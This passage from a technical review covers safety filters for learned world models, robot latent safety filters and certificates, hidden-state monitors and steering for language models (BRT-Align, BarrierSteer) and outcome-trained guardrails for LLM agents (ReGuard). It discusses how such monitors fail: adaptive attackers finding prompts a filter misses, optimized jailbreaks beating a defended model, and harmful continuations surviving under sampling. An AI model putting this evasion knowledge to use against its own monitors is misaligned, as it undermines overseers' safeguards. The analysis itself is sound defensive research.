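Kim and colleagues suggest using mutual information to check for this problem before deployment. Mutual information measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about a label. They estimated that a color image removes at least 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, and an infrared image at least 80%. Ordinary accuracy hides much of this gap. A classifier using the color images was right 87% of the time, but mainly because most images showed safe states. When safe and overheated images counted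 equally, its accuracy was 63%.

Training the network to reconstruct infrared images taught it how lifting the pan affects the heat, so the fallback policy chose the right action. But color images don't show temperature, so the filter still couldn't determine when to act, and it intervened over a wide range of temperatures.

A separate experiment tested failures that a camera cannot detect until they happen. The robot tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, over a plate. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, the color-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger did so only once.

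The team then used conformal prediction to set a threshold at which the filter would accept at most 12% of spill-causing movements, provided that new runs were exchangeable with the calibration runs. With the touch sensor, the filter could allow any movement with a predicted spill probability below 24%, but without it the limit had to be 2%. Calibration therefore controls how many spills the filter misses, but when the model lacks information, the filter has to reject more harmless movements.

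### One latent state, one answer

Suppose a car's camera takes a single image 30 m from a wall, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². At 10 m/s the value is 23.75, so the car can stop with plenty of room. At 30 m/s the value is −26.25 and a crash is unavoidable. The image is the same at both speeds, and therefore so is the latent state, so the filter must either let the car coast in both cases or make it brake in both.

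A better value network would not help, because it would receive the same numbers for both cars. Two successive images would show the speed, but the encoder might still discard it. A different encoder could fix this, but only if the sensors recorded the missing information.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that a common training method can produce an encoder that discards exactly what a controller needs. The method trains the network to predict its own next latent state. It also penalizes latent states that are too close together, since otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same point. Consider a system with two state variables and an action a:

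next x = 1.1 x + a

next y = 0.5 y + a

An encoder that keeps only y can predict its next latent state perfectly. If y is normally distributed, rescaling it also gives the required spread, so both training losses reach their minimum. But an uncorrected error in x grows by 10% per step, from 0.01 to more than 1 after 49 steps, and a controller that receives only y cannot correct it.

For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that a controller can stabilize the system from the latent state only if the latent state reflects every quantity that doesn't die out by itself. To address this, they train another network to reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. If the network reconstructs them exactly, the encoder must have kept every direction in which the actions can move the system during that time. But this training doesn't clearly lead the encoder to keep information about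 things the actions don't move, such as a fixed obstacle.

### When a latent certificate holds for the real system

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive conditions under which a proof about the latent model carries over to the real system. Their controller sees only the latent state z = E(x), where x is the true state and E is the encoder. A barrier function φ assigns a number to each latent state, and in the latent model it satisfies

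dφ/dt ≥ −α φ

This allows φ to fall quickly when it is large, but not to fall at all once it reaches zero. The real latent state moves slightly differently from the model's prediction. Let γ be the largest such difference in speed over all relevant true states, and let L be the most that φ can change per unit of distance in latent space. For the real system, then,

dφ/dt ≥ −α φ − Lγ

Now φ can drop below zero, but it can't fall below −Lγ/α, because the right-hand side is zero there. The real system stays safe if every latent state with φ at or above −Lγ/α is safe, so the designer has to leave a margin proportional to the model error.

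A simulation with two vehicles shows how the margin works. One vehicle had to stay at least 4.5 units from the other, which drove in a straight line. The encoder reduced six state variables to three: the relative position in two dimensions and the controlled vehicle's heading. The latent model left out a disturbance of up to 1 unit per second, so γ was 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin was 0.5, so the team designed the barrier for a distance of 5 units. The controlled vehicle kept the required distance even when the disturbance always pushed it towards the other.

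This encoder kept the relative position, the only quantity the safety rule depended on. In general, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe true state to it. If an encoder keeps a car's distance but not its speed, and the top speed is 30 m/s, only distances above 56.25 m count as safe. Without a top speed, no distance would count as safe, so the theorem would certify nothing.

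### A second margin for what the encoder discards

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure how much safety can vary among states that share a latent state. They call the set of all true states that the encoder maps to z the fiber of z. Let h(x) be a safety function of the true state that is negative when the state is unsafe, and pick a reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is

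D(z) = sup over reachable states x in the fiber of ( h(x_z) − h(x) )

The defect is how much less safe the true state could be than the reference. If h is the car's value function, the reference speed is 10 m/s and the top speed is 30 m/s, the defect is 50 m at every distance.

The transfer theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The barrier function satisfies the condition above in the latent model, and γ and L are finite.
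2. The fiber defect is at most D_max on every fiber that the system can reach.
3. The barrier function never overstates the safety of the reference state, so φ(z) ≤ h(x_z).

If φ starts at or above −Lγ/α, then at all later times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max)

The proof uses Lutkus and colleagues' argument to show that φ never falls below −Lγ/α. The reference state is at least as safe as φ indicates, and the true state is at most D(z) less safe than the reference state.

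Because the final bound is negative, it doesn't yet prove that the system is safe. The designer has to raise the barrier by both margins and check that the barrier condition still holds at the new boundary. If φ is the car's distance from the wall minus 6.25 m, the stopping distance at 10 m/s, then raising the barrier by the defect alone keeps the car at least 56.25 m from the wall, as if it were always driving at top speed.

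Whether the defect is finite depends on how the discarded part of the state behaves. Mootz and colleagues use a small example in which the encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂:

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − a x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2

With x₁ fixed at 0.5 and no action, the barrier 1 − x₁ stays at 0.5. If a is positive, x₂ settles at 0.5/a. With a = 0.8 and starting values of x₂ up to 0.8, the defect is 0.4 and h never drops below 0.1. If a is less than 0.5, x₂ rises above 1 and the system becomes unsafe, even though the barrier is still 0.5.

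If a is negative, x₂ can grow without limit, and no certificate based on x₁ can exist. Suppose a = −1 and x₁ = 0. A run that starts with x₂ = 0 has h = 1 forever. A run that starts with x₂ = 0.01 becomes unsafe after 5.3 seconds. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, and the latent model predicts the latent states perfectly. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions could tell the runs apart, even if it compared predictions with outcomes.

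This impossibility requires all three features of the example: x₂ never affects the latent state, it grows by itself, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If x₂ affected x₁, a controller could in principle infer x₂ from past latent states. If the loss of safety levelled off, a cautious certificate could allow for the worst case. For linear systems, under some technical conditions, Mootz and colleagues prove that the defect is finite if safety doesn't depend on any hidden quantity that grows by itself, and that otherwise no continuous certificate exists.

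### Measuring the margins without the true state

An engineer can partly measure the model error γ from images by encoding two successive images and comparing the actual change in the latent state with the predicted one. But γ is the largest error over all relevant states, and finite data alone cannot bound it, as with the brake tests. Lutkus and colleagues estimated γ = 0.0183 and L = 25.6 for a learned encoder of a cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) by checking a grid of true states in simulation. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous verification.

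Nath and colleagues' conformal bound on the prediction error avoids the worst case and needs only encoded images, but it covers a plan of fixed length, not all future time.

The fiber defect is harder to measure because its definition uses both the true state and the safety function, which a robot working from images doesn't have. Mootz and colleagues estimated it for a simulated cartpole on a 4 m track, where h ran from 0 at either end to 1 in the middle. They first tried a hand-made encoder that kept only the pole's angle and rotation speed. In two runs with identical latent histories, the cart left the track at opposite ends, after 1.8 seconds in one and 9.0 seconds in the other.

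They then trained 60 encoders that compressed the four state variables into two numbers. Half had an extra training loss that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable. The model error didn't indicate which encoders had kept the position, since it averaged 0.96 without the extra loss and 1.29 with it. But the median estimated defect was 0.80 without the loss and 0.03 with it.

With α = 4, the estimated margins left room for a certified region with 29 of the 30 encoders that had the extra loss. They left none with the 29 ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track. The team excluded the remaining ordinary encoder because it let the cart leave the track. A large defect thus prevented the theorem from ruling out failure, but the cart usually stayed on the track anyway. The result depends on α, because a smaller α increases the model-error margin. With α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders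 with the extra loss had room for a certified region.

The team uses these numbers to diagnose the problem rather than to certify safety, because they come from sampled states. Computing them also required true states from the simulator during training. In a laboratory, an extra sensor could sometimes serve the same purpose, as the infrared camera did for the wax, but the researchers would have to know which hidden quantity matters.

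*From Points to Sets* (2026) addresses the related problem of uncertain state estimates. Its method passes the whole set of possible states through the encoder and uses the lowest certificate value in the result. With this method, a simulated quadrotor carrying a hanging load flew through a gate without collision in five of five trials, compared with one of five when the certificate used a single estimated state. Better sensors would shrink the set of possible states but not a fiber, the set of states that the encoder maps to the same point, because a fiber depends on what the encoder discards.

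### Counting the safe actions that a filter must refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues replace the fiber defect with a number that an engineer can get by counting recorded actions. Each action needs only a label, which is "hazard" if the fallback policy cannot keep the system out of failure afterwards and "safe" otherwise.

Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose the data fall into three cells:

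| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards and 60 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse everything in B and C, including those 60 safe actions. It can accept every other cell, so 60% is the lowest share of safe actions it can refuse. The same argument proves the result for any number of cells.

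The example also shows how sensitive the measure is. If the filter accepted cell B, it would miss one hazard in ten but refuse only 10% of safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% if a single cell contains all the data and zero if each cell contains one action. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can separate actions within a cell as long as their latent states differ, so the overlap is not a lower limit for such a classifier.

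For the filter itself, Mootz and colleagues train a classifier to score how dangerous each action is. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out hazards, so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. Turning this into a statement about safety requires several more assumptions:

- The system's next state depends only on its present state and the action, without random disturbances.
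- The fallback policy's action depends only on the present state.
- From the starting state, the fallback policy can reach a region within a fixed number of steps, without failing on the way, and stay safe there forever.
- The encoder and classifier were fixed before calibration, and new hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards.

If the filter rejects an action, the fallback policy takes one more step along a path that is already safe, so the system can still recover. The system can lose the ability to recover only if the filter accepts a hazard, which happens with probability at most δ per action. With δ = 0.02, the bounds for 60 consecutive actions add up to 1.2, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a run of that length.

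### Three ways to use the safety labels

The team compared three encoder designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. The filter received camera images and the ball's position and speed. A block stood at a random place in the maze, and only the images showed it. When the filter refused an action, the ball braked. The data came from 3,000 runs with random pushes.

In the simplest design, the classifier used the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second design also trained the world model to predict safety labels. The third kept the original world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. All three filters used δ = 0.02.

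| | World model without labels | World model with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached, when reachable | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in a collision with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
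| Runs that ended in a collision with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The filters were calibrated to accept about the same share of all hazards, and they did, but the first two missed far more of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal bound permits this because it covers only the average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it by catching most of the hazards caused by walls, even if it misses many caused by the block.

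To test whether each encoder retained the block's position, the team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position. The same push was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing both pushes in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter with the separate encoder got 86% of the pairs right.

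The ordinary world model was already trained with the action reconstruction that Toso and colleagues recommend, but it still lost information about the block. This is consistent with the limit of their method, since the pushes move the ball but not the block. Adding safety labels to the same training helped with only 10% of the pairs.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. The filter with the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72% and prevented most of the collisions. The other two filters allowed fewer wall collisions, but in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal, they stopped the ball before it reached a goal or hit anything.

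The ranking of the three encoders barely changed when the team halved or doubled the number of latent cells, and the separate encoder always had the lowest overlap. But the experiment covers one maze and one world model, and the team trained each of the first two designs only once. They also calibrated the filters on random pushes rather than the planner's, so the conformal bound doesn't cover the runs with the planner.

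## Text generation: predicting and steering away from harmful completions

Engineers know the exact dynamics of a language model that only writes text, which they don't for any robot. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), a decoding rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Anyone with the model's weights can run the real system as often as they like instead of relying on a simulation.

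*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis to text generation. Its filter, BRT-Align, predicts whether a response will become offensive and, if so, changes the model's internal state mid-response.

### From tokens to a safety value

The text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. In practice, the model works from a cache of numbers computed from every earlier token, which saves it from processing the whole text again. The cache grows with each token, which makes it an impractical input for a value function. Karnik and Bansal replace it with a vector z of fixed length, the output of the model's 20th layer for the latest token. They build the filter in four steps:

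1. Assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. This makes the process deterministic, and they treat the next vector as a function of the present one.
2. Define the margin with an existing text classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets. If c is the classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive, the margin is 0.5 − c.
3. Have the model respond to prompts from a dataset called BeaverTails, and train a network to predict V(z), the lowest margin in the rest of the response if nobody intervenes.
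4. Evaluate V at every token. If it is zero or negative, the monitor raises a flag, and the system can stop the response or pass it to a person.

The filter can also steer the model's output. If V(z) is above a threshold α, the filter does nothing. Otherwise, it samples many small vectors ε of length at most R and picks the one with the highest V(z + ε), and the model continues from z + ε.

One version of the value network learns from the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.99. A simpler, supervised version learns to predict only the margin of the finished response.

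### Detection and false alarms

Karnik and Bansal tested BRT-Align on five open models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using three sets of prompts. The value networks were trained only on BeaverTails, so the other two sets, RealToxicity and UltraSafety, tested whether the networks generalize. Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods that treat generation as a dynamical system. SAP encloses the safe latent states in a region with flat sides, and RE-Control learns a value function for the finished response. The table shows the four monitors' results on one model, Llama2-7b.

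| Monitor | Offensive responses flagged | Inoffensive responses not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BRT-Align, discounted | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| BRT-Align, supervised | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

BRT-Align was the only useful monitor of the three, but it would raise many false alarms because offensive responses are rare. The classifier marked 141 of every 1,000 Llama2-7b responses to BeaverTails as offensive. If the rates in the table hold there, the discounted version would flag 139 of those 141, along with about 215 inoffensive responses.

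Some of these false alarms may come from the scoring. The discounted version learns the lowest margin at any point in the response, but the test uses only the classifier's label for the finished text. A response that looks offensive halfway through and harmless at the end therefore counts as a false alarm.

### Why an exact value function would give its warning at once

On average, the discounted version first flagged an offensive response between the 7th and 12th token, depending on the model, while the supervised version took 10 to 29 tokens. Karnik and Bansal describe this as a warning 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but these figures are the position of the first flag in the response, not its distance from the first offensive word. The paper does include examples in which the flag came several words before an insult.

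Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole response. An exact value function would therefore be zero or negative for any prompt that leads to an offensive response, and the flag would come before the first token. The delay is a sign of error in the learned value function.

Discounting explains part of the delay. If the margin drops from 0.5 to −0.1 when the text turns offensive, the discounted value is still positive 19 or more tokens earlier. But the supervised version, which has no discount, flagged responses even later, so most of the delay probably comes from the difficulty of predicting a whole response from one vector.

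A system can also get the exact value for an unsteered response by letting the model finish it without showing it to the user, then running the classifier on each successive stretch of text. Using the learned value instead saves time, which matters if users see each token as it appears or if a filter has to compare many possible changes to the latent state.

### What counts as the state

A robot's encoder can map safe and unsafe states to the same latent state. The same problem almost never arises in a standard language model, even though a single vector replaces the whole cache. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that if the initial weights are random and the model trains by ordinary gradient descent, then with probability one, any two different prompts produce different vectors for the last token in the final layer. The proof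 assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. The paper also compares billions of pairs of prompts on six models, including at earlier layers, and finds no two with the same vector.

In an unsteered greedy run, the vector therefore almost certainly identifies the text and its continuation. But a value network must also be able to extract that information. Two prompts with very different continuations can have nearly identical vectors, because the theorem sets no minimum distance between the vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues can efficiently reconstruct a prompt from the vectors at all its positions, but leave reconstruction from the last vector alone to future work. Karnik and Bansal call their reduced state partially observable.

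Steering removes even the theoretical guarantee, because after an intervention the vector no longer determines what comes next. Suppose prompts A and B produce the vectors a and b. If the filter adds b − a while the model is responding to A, the vector becomes exactly b, but the cache still contains A. The response will generally differ from the one the model would give to B, although V is the same for both.

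### Whether steering works

The value function V describes what happens without steering, so the set of flagged states can be larger than the backward reachable tube. If V were exact, an unflagged response would stay inoffensive under greedy decoding. Steering might still keep a flagged response inoffensive, but V cannot be used to determine whether it could, because the network learned only from unsteered responses.

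The search can also go far outside the training data. For Qwen2-1.5B, the longest layer-20 vector had length 80, but the search radius R was 100. Almost all the volume of a ball in 1,536 dimensions, the size of these vectors, lies near its surface, so if the samples are spread evenly through the ball, nearly every change is longer than any vector the model produced. Picking the highest value among many samples also favors overestimates, as it did for the ensemble of highway filters.

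The evidence for steering is therefore empirical. The table gives results for the discounted version, averaged over the three sets of prompts. "Repaired" is the share of originally offensive responses that the classifier no longer marked as offensive.

| Model | Offensive, no steering | Offensive, BRT-Align | Repaired, BRT-Align | Repaired, SAP | Repaired, RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% | 3.2% | 85% | 12% | 33% |
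| Llama2-7b | 9.9% | 4.1% | 73% | 19% | 48% |
| Ministral-8B | 7.5% | 3.4% | 69% | 22% | 38% |
| Falcon-7B | 3.9% | 3.0% | 54% | 30% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.9% | 1.7% | 67% | 40% | 40% |

The repair rates overstate the benefit of steering. BRT-Align repaired 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive responses, which should have left about 0.6% of all responses offensive, but 1.7% were. Some of the gap may come from averaging over different datasets, and the overall figures come from a single training run. Even so, steering probably made some harmless responses offensive. SAP and RE-Control each repaired 40% of this model's offensive responses, yet the overall share of offensive responses rose slightly, to 2.0%. A method that changed responses at random would also repair many offensive ones while making some harmless ones offensive. The overall share is therefore the fairer measure. BRT-Align more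 than halved it for three models but barely reduced it for gpt-oss-20b.

Steering also made some responses less coherent. Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and response. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, this similarity was 0.47 for Qwen2-1.5B with BRT-Align and 0.56 with SAP or RE-Control. In one example, steering replaced a violent passage with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". BRT-Align was usually two to four times as fast as the other methods, taking 0.8 seconds per response on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 1.6 for SAP and 3.0 for RE-Control. The paper doesn't give the time without steering.

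### The classifier as both target and judge

The same classifier is used to define failure in training and to test whether steering has worked. If it misses some kind of offensive text, the value network is trained to treat that text as safe, and the test counts it as a success. Karnik and Bansal also chose α and R based on results from the BeaverTails test prompts, one of the three sets in the final averages.

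The classifier detects only offensive language, so a polite explanation of how to do something dangerous could pass. UltraSafety consists of 3,000 prompts that request harmful content and try to get around a model's safety training. Without steering, the classifier marked only 0.4% to 4.1% of the responses as offensive, depending on the model. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and jailbreaks would need other classifiers.

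The value function also covers only greedy decoding, whereas deployed models often sample tokens according to their probabilities. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found that four models refused every harmful request in a set of 100 under greedy decoding, but one assigned harmful continuations a probability of about 0.21.

An attacker can also search for prompts on which the filter fails, and the training procedure does not bound the value network's error on those prompts. Karnik and Bansal leave robustness against such adaptive attackers to future work.

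### The case for a monitor without a proof

A monitor can still be useful without any of these guarantees. If it only stops a response or sends it to a slower check, a missed offensive response is no worse than it would have been without the monitor. The operator needs to know how often the monitor misses offensive responses and how often it interrupts harmless ones, and can measure both on representative prompts. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that classifiers working on a model's hidden states are already useful in production systems.

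This argument is convincing for BRT-Align's monitor if its false alarms are tolerable. It is weaker for steering, which can spoil a response that would have been harmless. An engineer could certify the complete steered system by counting failures on fresh prompts, as with the highway filter, but the resulting bound would not cover prompts an attacker chooses.

### What barrier methods prove about text

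BarrierSteer, the method that Tran and colleagues propose, learns barrier functions from hidden states labelled safe or unsafe, and combines them into a single barrier B. When a hidden state h violates a barrier, the method changes its movement u so that

∇B(h) · u + α B(h) ≥ 0

where α is now the steering strength. Their theorem states that this locally preserves safety if B is already positive and otherwise moves h towards the learned safe set. It assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller chooses, with no dynamics of its own. Under that assumption, the controller can meet the condition wherever the gradient of B is not zero, whatever B represents. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how later layers turn h into a token, or how that token affects the next hidden state.

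Tran and colleagues state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee for text, and that one correction may not be enough to bring the hidden state into the safe set. In their tests, standard jailbreaks rarely succeeded against the filter, but attacks optimized against the defended model succeeded considerably more often.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models the generator's own dynamics, but in an idealized form. It treats the passage through the model's layers as continuous time and controls the first token's vector to influence the last one. The paper proves that a smooth toxicity score stays below its limit by a chosen margin. The proof requires a suitable starting state and unlimited control, and it holds only while the control can still affect the score.

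Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens moving on a circle. Of 150 runs, 1.3% violated the margin, possibly because the computer updated the control only at discrete moments, but none crossed the toxicity limit itself. The researchers make no claims about deployed language models.

### Which outputs a prompt-writer can reach

BRT-Align predicts what a model will write if nobody intervenes. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, study what a user can get it to write. They treat a dialogue as a control system in which the user's prompts are the actions. The state is the text itself, so no encoder can lose information. A function h measures some property of each response x_t, such as its length. From an opening text x₀, the reachable set after t turns is

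R(x₀, t) = { y : some sequence of prompts leads to h(x_t) = y }

To estimate this set, the method divides the possible measurements into N bins and draws m prompt sequences at random. If a bin has probability at least p, all m draws miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. Adding this up over N bins and requiring a total of at most δ gives

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

The theorem also requires m to be at least N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every bin whose probability is at least p. With 10 bins, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 528 draws. The calculation can be done without knowing the model and resembles Lin and Bansal's count of rollouts without a failure.

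For a safety test, the two bins could be "harmful" and "harmless". With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 3,688 draws. If none is harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that prompts from the same distribution produce harm less than once in 1,000 times. The probability is over the prompts that the tester draws and, if the model samples its tokens, the model's randomness. An attacker looks for the rare prompts that this bound does not rule out. Sampling can prove that harm is reachable by producing one harmful response, but it cannot prove that harm is unreachable. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not transfer to a different distribution of prompts or opening texts, or to a different measurement.

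A second theorem covers variation in the opening text. It estimates the set of outputs reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings, by sampling several openings and keeping only the outputs reached from all of them. Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.1 and call a model fully controllable if this set covers the whole range of outputs.

In the main experiment, a user asked three small language models for a story with a given level of formality and corrected them over five turns. None was fully controllable from instructions alone. Adding five worked examples to the first prompt made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B fully controllable, but not SmolLM3-3B. The models often overshot the target even though the user told them the score of their last attempt.

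Success on one task did not reliably predict success on others. Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable when the user simply asked for an even or odd number, whereas Qwen3-4B was. Larger versions of Qwen were generally more controllable.

An output can also be reachable without the user knowing how to get it. Two image generators produced the full range of color saturation across many requests, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1.

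## Language-model agents: guardrails trained on simulated outcomes

When a monitor wrongly stops a chatbot's response, the user loses an answer. Stopping can do more damage when the language model is an agent, a program that clicks, buys or steers on someone's behalf. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent driving a car fast towards an obstacle. If the guardrail (the filter around the agent) blocks it from steering, that can cause the crash.

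The ReGuard guardrail replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Like the robot filters, it combines a value function with a fallback policy, but it takes text as input.

### Defining failure by outcomes

ReGuard's margin depends on what happens in the world after the agent acts, whereas BRT-Align's came from a classifier that judged the text itself. A polite sentence that leads to a collision therefore counts as a failure under ReGuard. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

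Someone has to measure these outcomes thousands of times, so training takes place in a simulator:

1. The simulator describes the situation in words, such as the car's heading and its distance from each obstacle. Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about 1 billion parameters, receives the description and picks an answer. Early in training, most answers are random.
2. The simulator carries out the answer and calculates the new margin from the true state.
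3. A language model normally gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on the discounted safety equation, with γ = 0.99, turns each score into Q(z, a), the value of picking token a in latent state z.
4. In operation, Q serves as the value in a least-restrictive filter, and the fallback policy favors the tokens with the highest values.

The model can choose from about 128,000 tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point in a sentence. Pandya and colleagues therefore limited the choice to the smallest group of tokens that holds 90% of the original model's probability. Developers usually keep a language model coherent during reinforcement learning by penalizing departures from the original model. The team left this penalty out because it would shift the values so that zero no longer separated safe from unsafe.

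### Driving from a written description

In the main experiment, a car moved at constant speed along a simulated track with two round obstacles. At each step, the agent answered a multiple-choice question about whether to steer left, go straight or steer right. A run succeeded if the car reached the far end without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

The team first let each policy drive by itself. For comparison, they trained a policy of the same kind that received the true position and heading instead of text. They also trained two "myopic" policies, which learned from a score for each individual answer. One was scored on whether its answer matched the true-state policy's choice, and the other on a language model's rating of the answer's safety. The remaining policies were existing language models with no extra training.

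| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, scored against the true-state policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, scored by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

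ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy given the true state, although training took 66 hours on one GPU instead of one hour. It also did far better than much larger models that lacked this training. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence about how newer models would drive.

The monitor was less reliable than the success rate suggests. When the fallback policy could keep the car safe after a proposed action, the monitor correctly accepted the action 99% of the time. But it also accepted 44% of the actions after which the fallback policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the value function overestimates the fallback policy. The error must come from the trained network rather than from discounting, which errs on the cautious side in reach-avoid tasks like this one.

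### One guardrail for several agents

The team then tested ReGuard as a guardrail for three Llama models of increasing size, without retraining it for each one. Unlike an exact value function, a learned one isn't guaranteed to protect every nominal policy, and a different agent may steer the car into states that were rare in training. ReGuard still gave the highest success rate with all three. This is encouraging, but the models came from one family and were tested on one track with the obstacles in fixed places.

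The main competitor was LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail that classifies text. The original was not trained on driving prompts, so the team trained an equivalent on 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the very next state was a failure. This version had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a failure. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents, and a real car would still be on the road after its guardrail refused to continue.

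Giving LlamaGuard a fallback policy hardly helped, even when the fallback was the myopic policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs by itself. The prompts describe a car that travels 5 m between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 m. A monitor that predicts only the next state can warn only after steering can no longer prevent the crash, just as the braking car's margin turned negative too late.

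### A shopping cart and a stubborn driver

In the shopping experiment, an agent had to bring a cart to $50 or less before checkout and could remove at most five items. Success depended only on the final total, because a cart that starts over budget is already in the failure set. ReGuard, which took 150 hours to train for this task, succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without any extra training. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters succeeded with five, four and five carts, respectively. Eight carts are too few to establish that ReGuard is better than the Llama models. A simple solution is to remove the five most expensive items, which GPT-4o did in the run that the team examined.

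In the third experiment, the agent could only advise a driver, played by another language model, which then chose how to steer. In one version, the driver had no special instructions. In the other, it accepted only advice that sounded urgent and otherwise did something different from what the agent recommended.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Untrained model, every step | 82.4% | 16.6% |
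| Ordinary | ReGuard, every step | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, only when needed | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Needs urgency | Untrained model, every step | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, every step | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Needs urgency | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard, only when needed | 41.6% | 57.1% |

Advice clearly helped, and training on outcomes improved it most for the driver who responded only to urgency. But the adviser's prompt included that fact about the driver, along with the correct steering action, calculated from the true state. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could phrase advice persuasively, since the harder problem of choosing the action was already solved. Even when used only when needed, ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the driver who needed urgency.

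Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that gives reliable information about safety outcomes, which many agent tasks lack. They also acknowledge that each guardrail covers a single definition of failure, fixed before training, so a user with a different budget or a different idea of harm might need a new one. They give no formal guarantee that the guardrail will keep an agent safe, but suggest adding a statistical guarantee after training, as Lin and Bansal did for the three cars.

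### When an average hides a disaster

A statistical test of the finished guardrail would be useful because the underlying theory has a gap even if training is perfect. For an agent in latent state z, the value equation in *From Refusal to Recovery* is

V(z) = max over actions a of min{ l(s′), average of V(z′) }

where s′ and z′ are the next true state and the next latent state. Like the equation behind the bag filter, it averages over what could happen next.

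Suppose an agent can make a payment that looks harmless at first. The next margin is 1 whatever happens. With probability 0.99, the agent can keep the margin at 1 from then on. With probability 0.01, the payment starts a chain of charges that no later action can stop, and the margin will fall to −10. The average is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

so the guardrail allows the payment. A worst-case equation would give −10 and block it.

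The error accumulates over a run because each average is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. If the nominal policy makes such a payment at every step, the guardrail approves each one with the same value of 0.89. After 100 payments, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

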